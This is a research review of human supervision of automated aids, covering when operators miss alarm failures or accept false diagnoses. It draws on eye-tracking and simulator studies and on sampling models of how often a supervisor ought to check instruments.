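Together, the two experiments suggest that people treat the aid's alarm and its diagnosis as separate functions. This is sensible if the two fail independently. But if both depend on the same faulty sensor, an operator who has seen the aid miss a fault should also become suspicious of its diagnoses.

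Bahner and colleagues contrast their result with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread from one function of a system to others. Beyond the training effects, they also argue that omission and commission errors are independent. Participants who made one type of error were no more likely to make the other, and those who watched closely between alarms did not check diagnoses more thoroughly. But with only 23 participants, 17 of whom followed the false diagnosis, a moderate link could easily have gone undetected. The contrast between the two training experiments is better evidence because the researchers controlled which failure participants experienced.

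A supervisor therefore cannot assume that an operator who checks every diagnosis thoroughly also watches the plant while the aid is silent.

### When the automation keeps working

The best-known experiments on missed faults come from flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for engine malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch themselves. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either low or high through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

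After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review of complacency gives the detection rates as 33% and 82%, respectively. When participants had no other task, they detected nearly all the failures, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

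The single-task result shows that people could read the gauges and recognise a malfunction. They missed failures when steering and fuel management also needed their attention, which agrees with what Jones and Endsley found in the incident reports. The other tasks alone cannot explain the misses, because the constant-reliability and varying-reliability groups had the same tasks. People whose automation varied in reliability apparently kept watching it.

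Participants in such experiments encounter many failures in an afternoon, whereas a real operator may wait years for one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to that situation by studying monitoring for a single failure. Like the earlier experiment, their study found poor detection under highly reliable automation. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested reliability levels closer to those of real equipment (87%, 98% and 99.7%). Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand in three sessions of about 100 minutes while watching several displays that an automated system also monitored. The more reliable the system was, the fewer of its misses they detected and the longer they took to respond. Their monitoring did not improve with more time on the system.

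People may look less at automation that rarely fails, which would explain these results. They could also look as often as before but fail to notice a malfunction because they no longer expect one. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a record of where people looked, but Parasuraman's team and Bailey and Scerbo measured detection instead.

### Where people look while the alarm is silent

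Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, recorded eye movements in a later version of the same flight simulation. Their 65 participants tracked a moving target with a joystick, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. Each 10-minute block contained 16 engine malfunctions, each lasting ten seconds unless the participant corrected it. One group had no alarm. The other four had an alarm that never sounded without a malfunction but detected only 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of them.

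The researchers report the share of malfunctions that the person and the alarm detected between them. Because the alarm's own share is known, we can estimate how many of the unreported faults people caught. With the most reliable alarm, for example, the person and the alarm together detected 95.83% of the malfunctions. The alarm detected 93.75%, which leaves 2.08 percentage points for the person. The alarm missed 6.25%, so the person caught about a third of the faults it missed (2.08 ÷ 6.25).

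| Malfunctions the alarm reported | Unreported malfunctions per person | Detected by person and alarm together | Share of unreported malfunctions the person caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 48 | 73.2% | 73% |
| 68.75% | 15 | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 12 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 6 | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 3 | 95.8% | 33% |

This calculation assumes that every malfunction the alarm reported counted as detected. If the researchers counted some of those as missed because participants failed to deal with them, the shares in the last column would be higher. The bottom row is the least certain, because each person in that group faced only three unreported malfunctions.

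The eye movements fit the pattern in the last column. Participants with the two most reliable alarms spent a small, steady share of their looking time on the gauges. The share grew from block to block in the group with the least reliable alarm, as it did in the group without an alarm. It grew only while the alarm was silent, when looking can reveal a fault the alarm has missed. The groups that watched the gauges more between alarms also caught more of the unreported faults.

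Even so, looking may not explain the whole difference. Unreported malfunctions were five times as common with the least reliable alarm as with the most reliable one, so participants had more reason to expect them and more practice at spotting them. People can also miss failures even when the gauges lie directly on top of the tracking display, where checking them hardly requires looking away.

The extra watching took attention from other work. Participants with the least reliable alarm began with the best tracking of any group, with an average error of 117.58 against 131.78 in the group without an alarm. Their error rose to 126.94 by the last block while the other groups improved, which left them at about the same level as everyone else.

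The group with the most reliable alarm still missed the fewest malfunctions overall, although the differences among the four alarm groups were not statistically significant. People in that group caught a smaller share of the faults their alarm failed to report, but there were far fewer of those faults. A low detection rate for unreported faults is therefore not a reason to use a less reliable alarm. How often someone should check a gauge that almost never shows a fault is a separate question.

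### Looking in quiet and busy periods

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) found in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that looking more did not protect pilots when they were busiest. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect alerts. A third group's alerts missed three of the ten failures and gave one false alarm, while a fourth group's missed one failure and gave three false alarms. The researchers told each group what to expect from its alerts, but not the exact rates.

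During quiet stretches, pilots with perfect alerts spent 5.7% of their looking time on the gauges, compared with 13.0% for pilots without alerts. Pilots whose alerts often missed failures spent 18.6%. As a result, they found fewer small ground targets (61%, compared with 89% in the group without alerts), though the differences in target detection were only marginally significant.

Wickens and colleagues' data do not really test whether the additional attention to the gauges improved the detection of system failures, although they write that it did not. They measured looking time only when workload was low, and every group detected every failure then, so more looking could not have improved the result. Detection fell only while pilots were busy examining a target. In those periods, pilots with the miss-prone alerts detected 58% of failures, compared with 92% for pilots without alerts.

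The looking time doesn't measure how often the pilots checked the gauges in the busy periods. It does show that a person can watch closely on average and still be vulnerable to missing a fault when another task takes over. For faults that last 30 seconds, as these did, the longest gap between two looks is more informative than an average over the whole flight.

The drone experiment also gives some support to the idea that people respond separately to misses and false alarms. Pilots with miss-prone alerts watched the gauges more while the alerts were silent, but when an alert sounded in a busy period they looked at the gauges after 4.0 seconds, about as fast as pilots with perfect alerts. Pilots whose alerts gave many false alarms took 16 seconds. The separation was not complete, however, because the pilots with many false alarms also spent 11.3% of their looking time on the gauges in quiet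 periods, about twice as much as those with perfect alerts, even though their alerts missed only one failure. The false alarms seem to have also made them less sure that a silent alert meant nothing was wrong.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned them when two aircraft were going to come too close. When the aid failed to report a conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it.

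The same controllers were compared with and without the aid, so a general difference between careful and careless controllers cannot explain the drop in looking. But those who missed the conflict may have differed from those who caught it in some other way, such as how much they trusted the aid, and that difference may have affected both their looking and their judgement.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied scanning and detection together in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. Their work suggests that people are especially likely to monitor highly reliable automation poorly when nobody has explained why it behaves as it does. An operator who knows which conditions make an aid unreliable can watch most closely under those conditions, instead of watching at a constant rate.

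### Controlling a system or only watching it

In most of these experiments, people performed some tasks by hand and only monitored the automated one. They might notice more faults if they controlled that task too, because they would have to look at the readings in order to act and could feel when the system stopped responding normally. But controlling also takes effort that they could otherwise use to look for faults.

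Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people detect faults better when they control a system by hand or when they monitor its automation. Gawron describes a series of studies by Kessel and Wickens in which people tracked a moving target or watched an autopilot track it. They noticed changes in the system's behaviour faster and more accurately when they were in control. But in 1977, Ephrath and Curry studied 15 professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft and found the opposite. The pilots overlooked some failures in the axis they were steering by hand, but none in an axis under automatic control.

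To reconcile these results, Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps a person detect a failure when it provides cues to the failure and leaves enough spare capacity to use them. Otherwise it only adds work. A tracking task is simple and its controls react immediately, so the person gets the cues easily. Landing an aircraft in turbulence takes so much effort that a pilot may have little attention left for noticing faults.

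A later experiment by Wickens and Kessel shows that monitoring and controlling use different capacities. When people were monitoring, mental arithmetic made them worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. When they were controlling, it was the second tracking task that made them worse at it.

Under a proposal known as Free Flight, pilots would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart from other aircraft, while air traffic controllers monitored. In *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001), Metzger and Parasuraman had professional controllers both control and monitor simulated traffic. The controllers flagged potential conflicts about 251 seconds in advance when they were in control and 197 seconds when they were monitoring. The delay occurred only in dense traffic, where monitoring slowed detection by almost two minutes.

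Controllers missed 65% of conflicts altogether in dense traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between the two roles. Monitoring therefore made controllers slower without clearly making them miss more. The distinction may be small in practice, because two minutes is a long time for two aircraft on converging paths, and whether a late detection counts as an omission depends on the deadline.

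Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, also compared controlling traffic with watching it, and recorded eye movements. Controllers worked through four 30-minute scenarios with moderate or heavy traffic. The number and duration of their fixations were about the same in both roles, but the order in which they looked at things changed.

The controllers' knowledge of the traffic did differ between the roles. They took longer to answer questions about the current situation when they were monitoring, and heavy traffic made this delay much worse. Heavy traffic had no such effect when they were in control. They also remembered the positions of more aircraft after controlling them than after watching them. Yet they did not notice any loss of awareness when monitoring, and rated their understanding of the traffic as equally good in both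 roles.

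## Why do some people look at everything and still miss the error?

When the air traffic controllers in Willems and Truitt's experiment monitored traffic, they moved their eyes about as much as when they controlled it, but they knew less about what was going on. In the spacecraft cabin simulation, some students opened every reading that would have exposed the aid's false diagnosis but still accepted it. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues reported the experiment with three versions of the aid and gave a full account of the 88-person experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a false diagnosis had made a complete check first.

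### Three routes to a commission error

Suppose the aid diagnoses a blocked oxygen valve when the real fault is a leak, and only the falling tank level contradicts the diagnosis. An operator who opens the flow reading but not the tank level before sending the repair order has checked incompletely and never sees the contradicting evidence, which was one click away.

Another operator opens both readings but does not notice that the tank is emptying. A third sees that the level is falling and knows that it would be steady if the valve were blocked, but discounts this evidence and follows the aid.

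Skitka, Mosier and Burdick explained commission errors by incomplete checking and by discounting information. The Berlin group added a third explanation, looking without noticing. This is a problem for any definition of complacency based on sampling, because someone who opens every necessary reading fully meets the standard even if they pay no attention to what the readings show.

Discounting differs from the other two failures because the operator has the facts but weighs them badly. Sensors can also fail, so an operator who sees one odd value after the aid has made 20 correct diagnoses has some reason to suspect the gauge first. In these experiments, however, the necessary readings were enough to show whether the diagnosis was correct, and the participants had learned how to interpret them.

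### Slowing down when a reading does not fit

In the experiment with three versions of the aid, 11 people made a complete check and still erred. To find out whether they had noticed the contradiction, Manzey's team compared how long participants spent on each reading they opened.

While the aid was right, people who later missed its error spent about as long on each reading as those who later caught it, so they were not hastier in general. When the aid gave the false diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace.

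The researchers inferred that the people who slowed down had noticed that the readings did not match the diagnosis. Someone who finds a tank emptying when it should be steady will probably look again, compare it with the flow and wonder which of the two is wrong. Someone who notices the mismatch but decides to trust the aid should also hesitate, because disregarding a gauge takes some thought. The people who erred did not slow down, which suggests that most of them had not noticed the mismatch.

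This evidence is indirect. The comparison of times covered all 18 people who erred, including seven who had not finished the check. Some of those seven may never have had a contradictory value on the screen, so they had no reason to slow down. Including their times could also mask hesitation by one or two of the other 11. And a person who is convinced that the aid is right might dismiss a strange reading almost immediately.

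People who caught the error had read at the same pace as everyone else until the contradiction appeared, so they more likely slowed down because they noticed it than the other way around. The result also does not show, then, that reading slowly helps people notice errors. Telling people to spend longer on each gauge might make them pause longer without helping them catch more errors.

### Asking people what they had seen

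Manzey and colleagues considered these data inconclusive and designed the 88-person experiment partly to settle the question. All participants used the most automated version of the aid, and half had received a false diagnosis before the one that ended the session.

The simulation stopped as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the diagnosis. The researchers then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. They had told participants to expect five 30-minute blocks, but the session ended after one or four blocks. Participants therefore could not predict when the session would end and had no reason to memorise the values.

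Eleven people followed the false diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both.

Only one of the 11 was aware of all the information that contradicted the aid. He could give no clear reason for following it.

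Among the five people who erred after a complete check, looking without noticing was therefore more common than discounting, by four to one. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who looked without noticing is about 28% to 99%, so the experiment is stronger evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

The man who could not recall the relation may also have made a different mistake from the other three. He could have read both values correctly, one after the other, but missed the contradiction because he did not compare them.

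### Memory, expectation and difficulty

Four of the five people who erred after a complete check could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. They may have noticed the contradiction and then forgotten it. Of the 77 people who rejected the false diagnosis, only four (5%) had the same failure of recall. At that rate, the expected number among the five would be about 0.25. By an exact test, the probability of such an imbalance arising by chance is about 1 in 5,000.

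That comparison probably makes forgetting look less likely than it was. People who rejected the diagnosis had thought about the contradiction and acted on it, which would have helped them remember it. Someone who briefly noticed an odd value and dismissed it would remember less. The lapses may also differ in kind, because the 77 were judged on whether they could recall the readings, while three of the four gave a wrong value. Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain all four cases, but a fleeting doubt that left no memory could explain one or two.

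Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, is harder to rule out. Manzey and colleagues thought it an unlikely explanation for the errors in the experiment with three versions of the aid, because the participants were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. This is a good argument that the participants could understand the readings, but a weaker one against confirmation bias, which can affect experts too.

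The answers in the 88-person experiment give confirmation bias some support. Three people reported a standard nitrogen flow, which is what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. They may have misread the gauge because they expected a normal flow. Or they may not have taken in the reading at all, and instead inferred a plausible answer from the diagnosis when asked, or guessed "standard" because a flow meter shows a standard value most of the time.

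Researchers could separate these explanations by reversing the fault. If the aid's wrong diagnosis implied low flow while the real flow was normal, people who relied on the diagnosis would report low flow, and people who guessed the usual value would report normal flow. Researchers would need another step to distinguish misreading from later reconstruction, such as asking for the value while the gauge was still on the screen. Under all of these explanations, people never noticed the contradiction, so their errors would still not count as discounting.

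The difficulty of the fault is unlikely to explain the errors in the experiment with three versions of the aid, because 13 of 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. It may explain some of the errors in the 88-person experiment, which had no group without an aid. If one person in 14 would have got the final fault wrong without help, about six of the 88 would have done so, compared with the 11 who did. This estimate is very rough, since it rests on a single error and possibly on a different fault, but automation may not have caused all 11 errors. Difficulty cannot easily explain the three wrong values, though, because a person who had forgotten what a low nitrogen flow means would still remember that it was low.

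### Where the errors arise

To catch a false diagnosis through a complete check, a person has to open every necessary reading, notice that the readings contradict the diagnosis, and act on the contradiction. Each of the three routes to a commission error is a failure at one of these steps. The chance of catching the error is therefore a product:

chance of catching the error = chance of opening every necessary reading × chance of noticing the contradiction after opening them × chance of acting on it after noticing

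The steps do not have to be independent, because each chance applies only to people who completed the step before.

In the 88-person experiment, six people failed to open everything, four failed to notice and one failed to act:

82/88 × 78/82 × 77/78 = 77/88

As percentages, the three chances are 93%, 95% and 99%, and together they give 87.5%.

In the experiment with three versions of the aid, the researchers did not ask participants what they had noticed, so noticing and acting have to be merged into one step:

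35/42 × 24/35 = 24/42

Here 83% of people opened everything, and 69% of those noticed the contradiction and acted on it, which gives 57%.

Both calculations assume that everyone who caught the error had opened all the necessary readings. Manzey and colleagues do not report whether they had, and the product leaves out anyone who caught the error after an incomplete check. If three of the 24 people who caught the error in the smaller experiment had checked incompletely, the product would be 21/42, and those three people would have to be added to reach 24/42.

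Even so, more errors in the smaller experiment followed a complete check (11) than an incomplete one (seven). The share of complete checkers who still erred was also larger than the share of all 24 participants who left the check unfinished, regardless of how many of the people who caught the error had checked completely. In the 88-person experiment, the counts were almost equal, with six errors after an incomplete check and five after a complete one.

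The formula also gives an idea of how many errors each kind of improvement could have prevented.

| | Three versions of the aid (42 people) | 88-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Caught the error | 24 | 77 |
| Would have caught it if everyone had opened every necessary reading | About 29 | About 83 |
| Would have caught it if every complete checker had noticed and acted | 35 | 82 |

In the smaller experiment, having everyone open every reading would have prevented about five of the 18 errors, and perfect attention to the readings people had already opened would have prevented 11. The figure of five is probably too optimistic, because it depends on people who skipped a reading noticing the contradiction as often as people who chose to open them all. Someone who skips a gauge because they trust the aid may not pay much attention to the gauge when they have to open it.

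The numbers are too small to show which step matters more in general. A split of 11 to seven could easily occur by chance even if errors before and after looking were equally common. But the split helps explain why the verification score did not distinguish the people who erred in that experiment from those who did not. The score covers only the first step, which most people completed, and most of the errors arose after it.

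### Gauges, cockpits and roads

Psychologists call the failure to notice clearly visible objects inattentional blindness. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes Neisser's classic demonstration, in which people watched a film of two teams passing a ball. They counted the passes accurately, but the vast majority did not notice a woman strolling across the court with an umbrella. The same paper describes how Strayer and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. Some participants talked on a phone while driving and others did not, and the researchers then gave them a surprise test on which roadside billboards they recognised.

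Manzey's team compares its results to this phenomenon. However, Neisser's viewers had no reason to look for a woman with an umbrella, while the students in the cabin simulation missed a value on a gauge they had opened to check. The researchers suggest that the students kept clicking through the check as they had been trained to, but no longer paid attention to the results. After many correct diagnoses in a row, a person can go through the whole routine without expecting to find anything wrong.

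People can miss automation failures even when the gauges are in their line of sight. In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman placed the automated gauges directly over the tracking task that participants performed by hand, and participants still missed failures. Their eyes were already on that part of the screen, so the distance between the displays cannot have been the main reason. They could have concentrated on the moving target and ignored the gauges on top of it, much as Neisser's viewers followed the ball.

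Eye tracking in a flight simulator has produced similar evidence. Modern autopilots have several modes, which determine what the aircraft will do next, and a cockpit indicator shows which one is active. A pilot who acts as if a different mode were active makes a mode error. According to Manzey and colleagues, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found in 2007 that pilots made mode errors even though they had looked at the indicator. The pilots may not have taken in what it showed, or they may have read it correctly without working out what it meant for the flight. Eye-tracking data cannot show which of these happened.

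Some evidence reaches the operator without any sampling. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots dealing with ice on the wings or the tailplane, two conditions that call for different responses. An aid identified the location of the ice, and in one version it also recommended what to do. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than without it, mainly because they followed it even though the motion they could feel from the aircraft contradicted it. They did not have to open a gauge to get this information, so incomplete sampling cannot explain the errors. The experiment does not show whether they failed to notice the cues or gave them too little weight.

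The clearest case of people looking straight at a problem and still failing to avoid it comes from driving. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people supervised a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the car's limitations and the drivers' own responsibility did not prevent this.

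Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected of the car and what it could do. A car standing in the lane is much harder to overlook than a number on a gauge, so most of these drivers plausibly saw the obstacle and expected the automation to deal with it. In terms of the product, they would have failed at the last step. In the cabin simulation, by contrast, only one person is known to have noticed the problem and not acted. The situations also differ in that the drivers had three seconds and received no false diagnosis that the road was clear, so their failure was closer to an omission error than to a commission error.

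*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of cars that steer and control their own speed under the driver's supervision, also suggests that the delay can come after the driver looks at the hazard. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation than when they drove by hand, and came closer to a collision. But they did not consistently look at the hazard later. Automation significantly changed how soon they first looked in only one case, a pedestrian on the left who turned out not to be a danger. The researchers suspect this result was due to chance, because the first look usually came before the pedestrian reached the edge of the road, when the dangerous and harmless versions of the event were still identical.

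The drivers may have recognised the hazard at once but manoeuvred late because they were waiting to see whether the car would respond. Waiting would be sensible if the car usually responded, but it uses up the time they need to step in if it does not.

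## How much checking is enough?

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake, or an operator who leaves a gauge unchecked, has not necessarily made a mistake. Checking takes time, and people who supervise machines usually have other things to do. To call someone's monitoring complacent, researchers need a standard for how much that person should have checked. They have derived such standards from how fast a reading can change and from how useful a new reading is relative to the time and effort of getting it.

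### How often to look at a moving dial

In the 1960s, John Senders, an early researcher in human factors, borrowed a result from communication engineering called the sampling theorem. It gives the number of readings someone needs to reconstruct a varying signal. Suppose a tank level rises and falls in a regular wave once every 100 seconds. A person who reads it every 100 seconds sees the same value each time and concludes that the level is steady. To follow the wave, they have to read it at least twice per cycle, or every 50 seconds. Real readings mix slow and fast fluctuations, and the frequency of the fastest is the signal's bandwidth, W. The rule is then:

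looks per second ≥ 2 × W

An instrument whose reading can change twice as fast therefore needs twice as many looks.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the rule. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, while a film camera recorded their eyes. The pointers moved randomly, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles per second. The students' looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth (W), following the equation 0.05 + 2.44 × W. The slope of 2.44 is close to the theoretical value of 2.

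Senders then ran similar experiments with six dials and got a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61 × W. For the fastest dial (0.48 cycles per second), the rule requires 0.96 looks per second, but people made about 0.47, roughly half as many. For the slowest (0.03 cycles per second), it requires 0.06, and people made about 0.20, more than three times as many.

One explanation is that people can see a pointer's speed as well as its position, which halves the number of looks they need, but that should have flattened the line for four dials too. In theory, six dials required no more looking than four, because the bandwidths in each set add up to 1.2 cycles per second, which requires 2.4 looks per second. The extra burden probably came from something the theorem leaves out. Senders suggested that people forgot the state of the slow dials and looked again.

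Eisma and his co-authors repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students, seven 90-second videos and a modern eye tracker. Their results closely matched Senders's, and the slope rose from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last. The match is surprising because Senders thought people had to learn each dial's bandwidth through long practice. His participants had at least ten hours of practice, while the students had 20 seconds with a single dial.

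The students seem to have relied mainly on what the pointers were doing at that moment. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast movement also attracted their gaze, even on a dial that usually moved slowly. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* lists three models that Senders used: periodic sampling at fixed intervals, random sampling with fixed probabilities, and conditional sampling, in which the next look depends on the state of the dials. The eye-tracking data favour conditional sampling.

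The students pressed the key within half a second of a threshold crossing only about half the time. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they responded in time to 31% of crossings, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. Yet they looked at the slowest dial more often than the theorem requires. People can therefore look at a dial often enough to reconstruct its signal but too rarely to catch an event on time.

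Another limitation for supervisors is that the theorem starts from how a reading normally varies, but a fault can make a steady reading change faster than it ever has before. To catch faults, an operator has to base the interval between looks on how quickly a fault becomes serious.

### What attracts and deters a look

Bandwidth is only one reason to look at an instrument. In 1950, Fitts and colleagues published a study of 40 pilots' eye movements during landings, and used the number of fixations on an instrument to measure its importance. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied monitoring, later suggested that the pilots may have looked at some instruments more often simply because the pointers on those instruments moved faster. Nobody could check this because Fitts's team had not recorded the pointers' movements.

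The SEEV model, which Wickens and colleagues introduced in 2003, includes both explanations. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much something stands out, and effort is the eye or head movement needed to look at it. Expectancy is how often a person expects something to change there, and value is how much it matters if they miss the change. In its simplest form, with a weight on each term, the model is:

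tendency to look = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Only expectancy and value give a person a good reason to look. Salience and effort can lead them away from the best strategy, as effort did in the replication by Eisma and colleagues. The slope relating looks to bandwidth was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen, but 0.44 when the fastest were in the corners, the layout that required the most eye movement. The replication did not test value, because every dial was equally important. It also could not fully separate salience from expectancy, since fast pointers are more noticeable and more likely to cross a threshold.

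In the spacecraft cabin simulation, a hidden tank level has no salience, and the operator has to click to see it. If the aid is reliable, the operator also has little reason to expect a surprise there, so only the value of the information favours checking it.

### The cost of a look

In a 1966 model, Jaime Carbonell treated instruments as a queue for a person's attention. Looking at one instrument postpones looking at the others, and the person accepts the risk that one of them will cross its limit in the meantime. The risk for each instrument is the probability of a crossing times the severity of the consequences, and it grows with the time since the last look. The best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk.

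Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, asked how long a supervisor should wait between readings if they reset the controls after each one. His method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, puts a value on information before anyone has obtained it. The supervisor lists the values the next reading could show, with their probabilities, and finds the best control setting for each. The average payoff from those settings, weighted by probability, is what the supervisor can expect after looking. It has to be compared with the best they could do without looking:

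value of a fresh reading = expected payoff after looking − best expected payoff without looking

The value of looking again is close to zero immediately after a look. It grows as the last reading goes out of date, and another look is worthwhile once its value outweighs the time and effort it takes.

A simplified case shows how long to wait between looks. Suppose each look causes a loss of c, and the loss per second from using an old reading starts at zero and increases by s every second. Over a wait of T seconds, the losses from the old reading add up to sT²/2, so the average total loss per second is c/T + sT/2. This is lowest when T = √(2c/s), where the losses from the old reading equal the loss from a new look. If c becomes four times as large, the best wait only doubles.

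People do not follow such a schedule closely. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had participants predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each sample and for the squared error of their predictions. They departed from the optimal strategy in consistent ways. For example, they avoided long waits even when waiting was best, so the usual worry that supervisors look too little does not always apply.

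Sheridan and Rouse also worked out the kind of signal for which each person's behaviour would have been closest to optimal. This helps separate carelessness from a mistaken belief. An operator who thinks an aid is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses, when it is actually wrong once in 50, may check exactly as much as that belief justifies.

### When is a diagnosis worth checking?

The same comparison of value and cost applies to checking an aid's diagnosis. A check is worthwhile when:

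chance the aid is wrong × chance the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

In an invented example, an aid gives a false diagnosis 2% of the time, a check catches 80% of these errors, and each uncaught error causes a 600-second delay. On average, a check saves 0.02 × 0.80 × 600 = 9.6 seconds, so it is worth making if it takes less time than that. If the aid's error rate falls to 1%, the check is worth making only if it takes less than 4.8 seconds.

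Now suppose a check takes six seconds. The table shows what happens over 1,000 diagnoses if the operator checks all of them or none.

| Aid's error rate | Operator checks | False diagnoses | Not caught | Seconds spent checking | Seconds of delay | Total seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 20 | 4 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 8,400 |
| 2% | None | 20 | 20 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1% | All | 10 | 2 | 6,000 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
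| 1% | None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

An operator who wants to lose as little time as possible should check everything when the aid's error rate is 2% and nothing when it is 1%. The better aid makes half as many errors, but ten go undetected instead of four, because the chance of missing any given error rises from 20% to 100%. The operator still loses less time in total, 6,000 seconds instead of 8,400.

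Real operators would not switch so abruptly. Some checks are quicker than others and some errors do more damage, so operators would drop the slowest and least useful checks first. It is still rational to check an aid less as it gets more reliable, and each remaining error is then more likely to go uncaught. The total number of uncaught errors rises only if checking declines faster than the aid improves.

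People may also become less likely to catch an error as errors become rarer, if they stop expecting them. At a 1% error rate, a check that catches only 40% of errors is worth 2.4 seconds of a person's time. Checking less would then lead people to notice fewer errors, which would lead them to check even less.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If an uncaught error wasted 6,000 seconds, a 48-second check would be justified even with the better aid. Operators' interests can conflict with their employers', because the operator spends time on the check while the company or the public bears most of the loss. An operator may therefore skip a check that is well worth making for everyone else.

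Applying the rule to the sleep-loss experiment raises doubts about what counts as good performance in the laboratory. During the day, participants took an average of 19.6 seconds to check a correct diagnosis. If 2% of diagnoses are wrong and checking catches 80% of those errors, a check that long saves time on average only if an uncaught error wastes more than 1,225 seconds, or about 20 minutes. In the cabin simulation, a wrong repair order wastes 60 seconds on the repair, plus the time it takes to find the real cause. Judged by time alone, many of the checks were probably not worth making. But participants had other reasons to check, since the experimenters had warned them to, and a life-support fault would endanger a real crew.

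An operator also has to estimate the aid's error rate, and a run of correct diagnoses is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Participants in that experiment saw 36 correct diagnoses before the false one. An aid that was wrong 8% of the time would still produce such a run about once in 20 tries. With the 600-second loss in the invented example, an 8% error rate would justify a check of up to 38 seconds. Someone who stops checking after 36 correct diagnoses may therefore be weighing the time a check takes against the time an error would lose correctly, but be far too confident in the aid.

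### Which readings to open

The chance that a check catches an error depends on which readings a person opens, though the break-even rule treats it as fixed. In a second invented example, a system has ten readings, two of which bear on the fault, and an operator opens five at random. The chance of leaving both relevant readings closed is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. The operator has a 78% chance of seeing the evidence if either reading is enough to expose the fault, but only a 22% chance if both are needed.

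Opening half the readings can thus be a fairly good check or a poor one, depending on the fault. The next table gives the chances for other numbers of readings.

| Readings opened at random | Chance if either reading exposes the fault | Chance if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 38% | 2% |
| 5 of 10 | 78% | 22% |
| 8 of 10 | 98% | 62% |
| 9 of 10 | 100% | 80% |

An operator who knows which two of the ten readings matter can open only those and have all the evidence with a sampling share of 20%, while another who opens the eight irrelevant ones has a share of 80% and none of the evidence. This is why the verification score is based on a task analysis instead of a count of every reading in the system.

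When both readings are needed to settle a diagnosis, checking only one may be worse than checking neither, because it takes time and still leaves the diagnosis unsettled. The break-even rule would favour checking both or neither.

An operator who always opens the same five readings will always have the evidence for some faults on screen, but will never see the evidence for others. Averaged over all possible pairs of readings, the chances are the same 78% and 22% as for random sampling, but the operator misses the same faults every time, so they can keep recurring. Even with the right readings open, the operator might not notice what they show.

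### Does a miss prove complacency?

An operator can follow the best available strategy and still miss faults. In the first invented example, the operator who minimises lost time accepts all ten of the better aid's false diagnoses. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the general argument in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003. A person can look closely at only one instrument at a time, so even with optimal sampling some faults will appear and become serious between two looks. Looking more often at one instrument means looking less often at another. A missed fault therefore does not prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers have to calculate the optimal sampling rate and find that the operator looked less often.

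Moray called monitoring at the optimal rate "eutactic" and monitoring above it "sceptical". A sceptical operator therefore wastes effort, though nobody is likely to blame them for it. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design.

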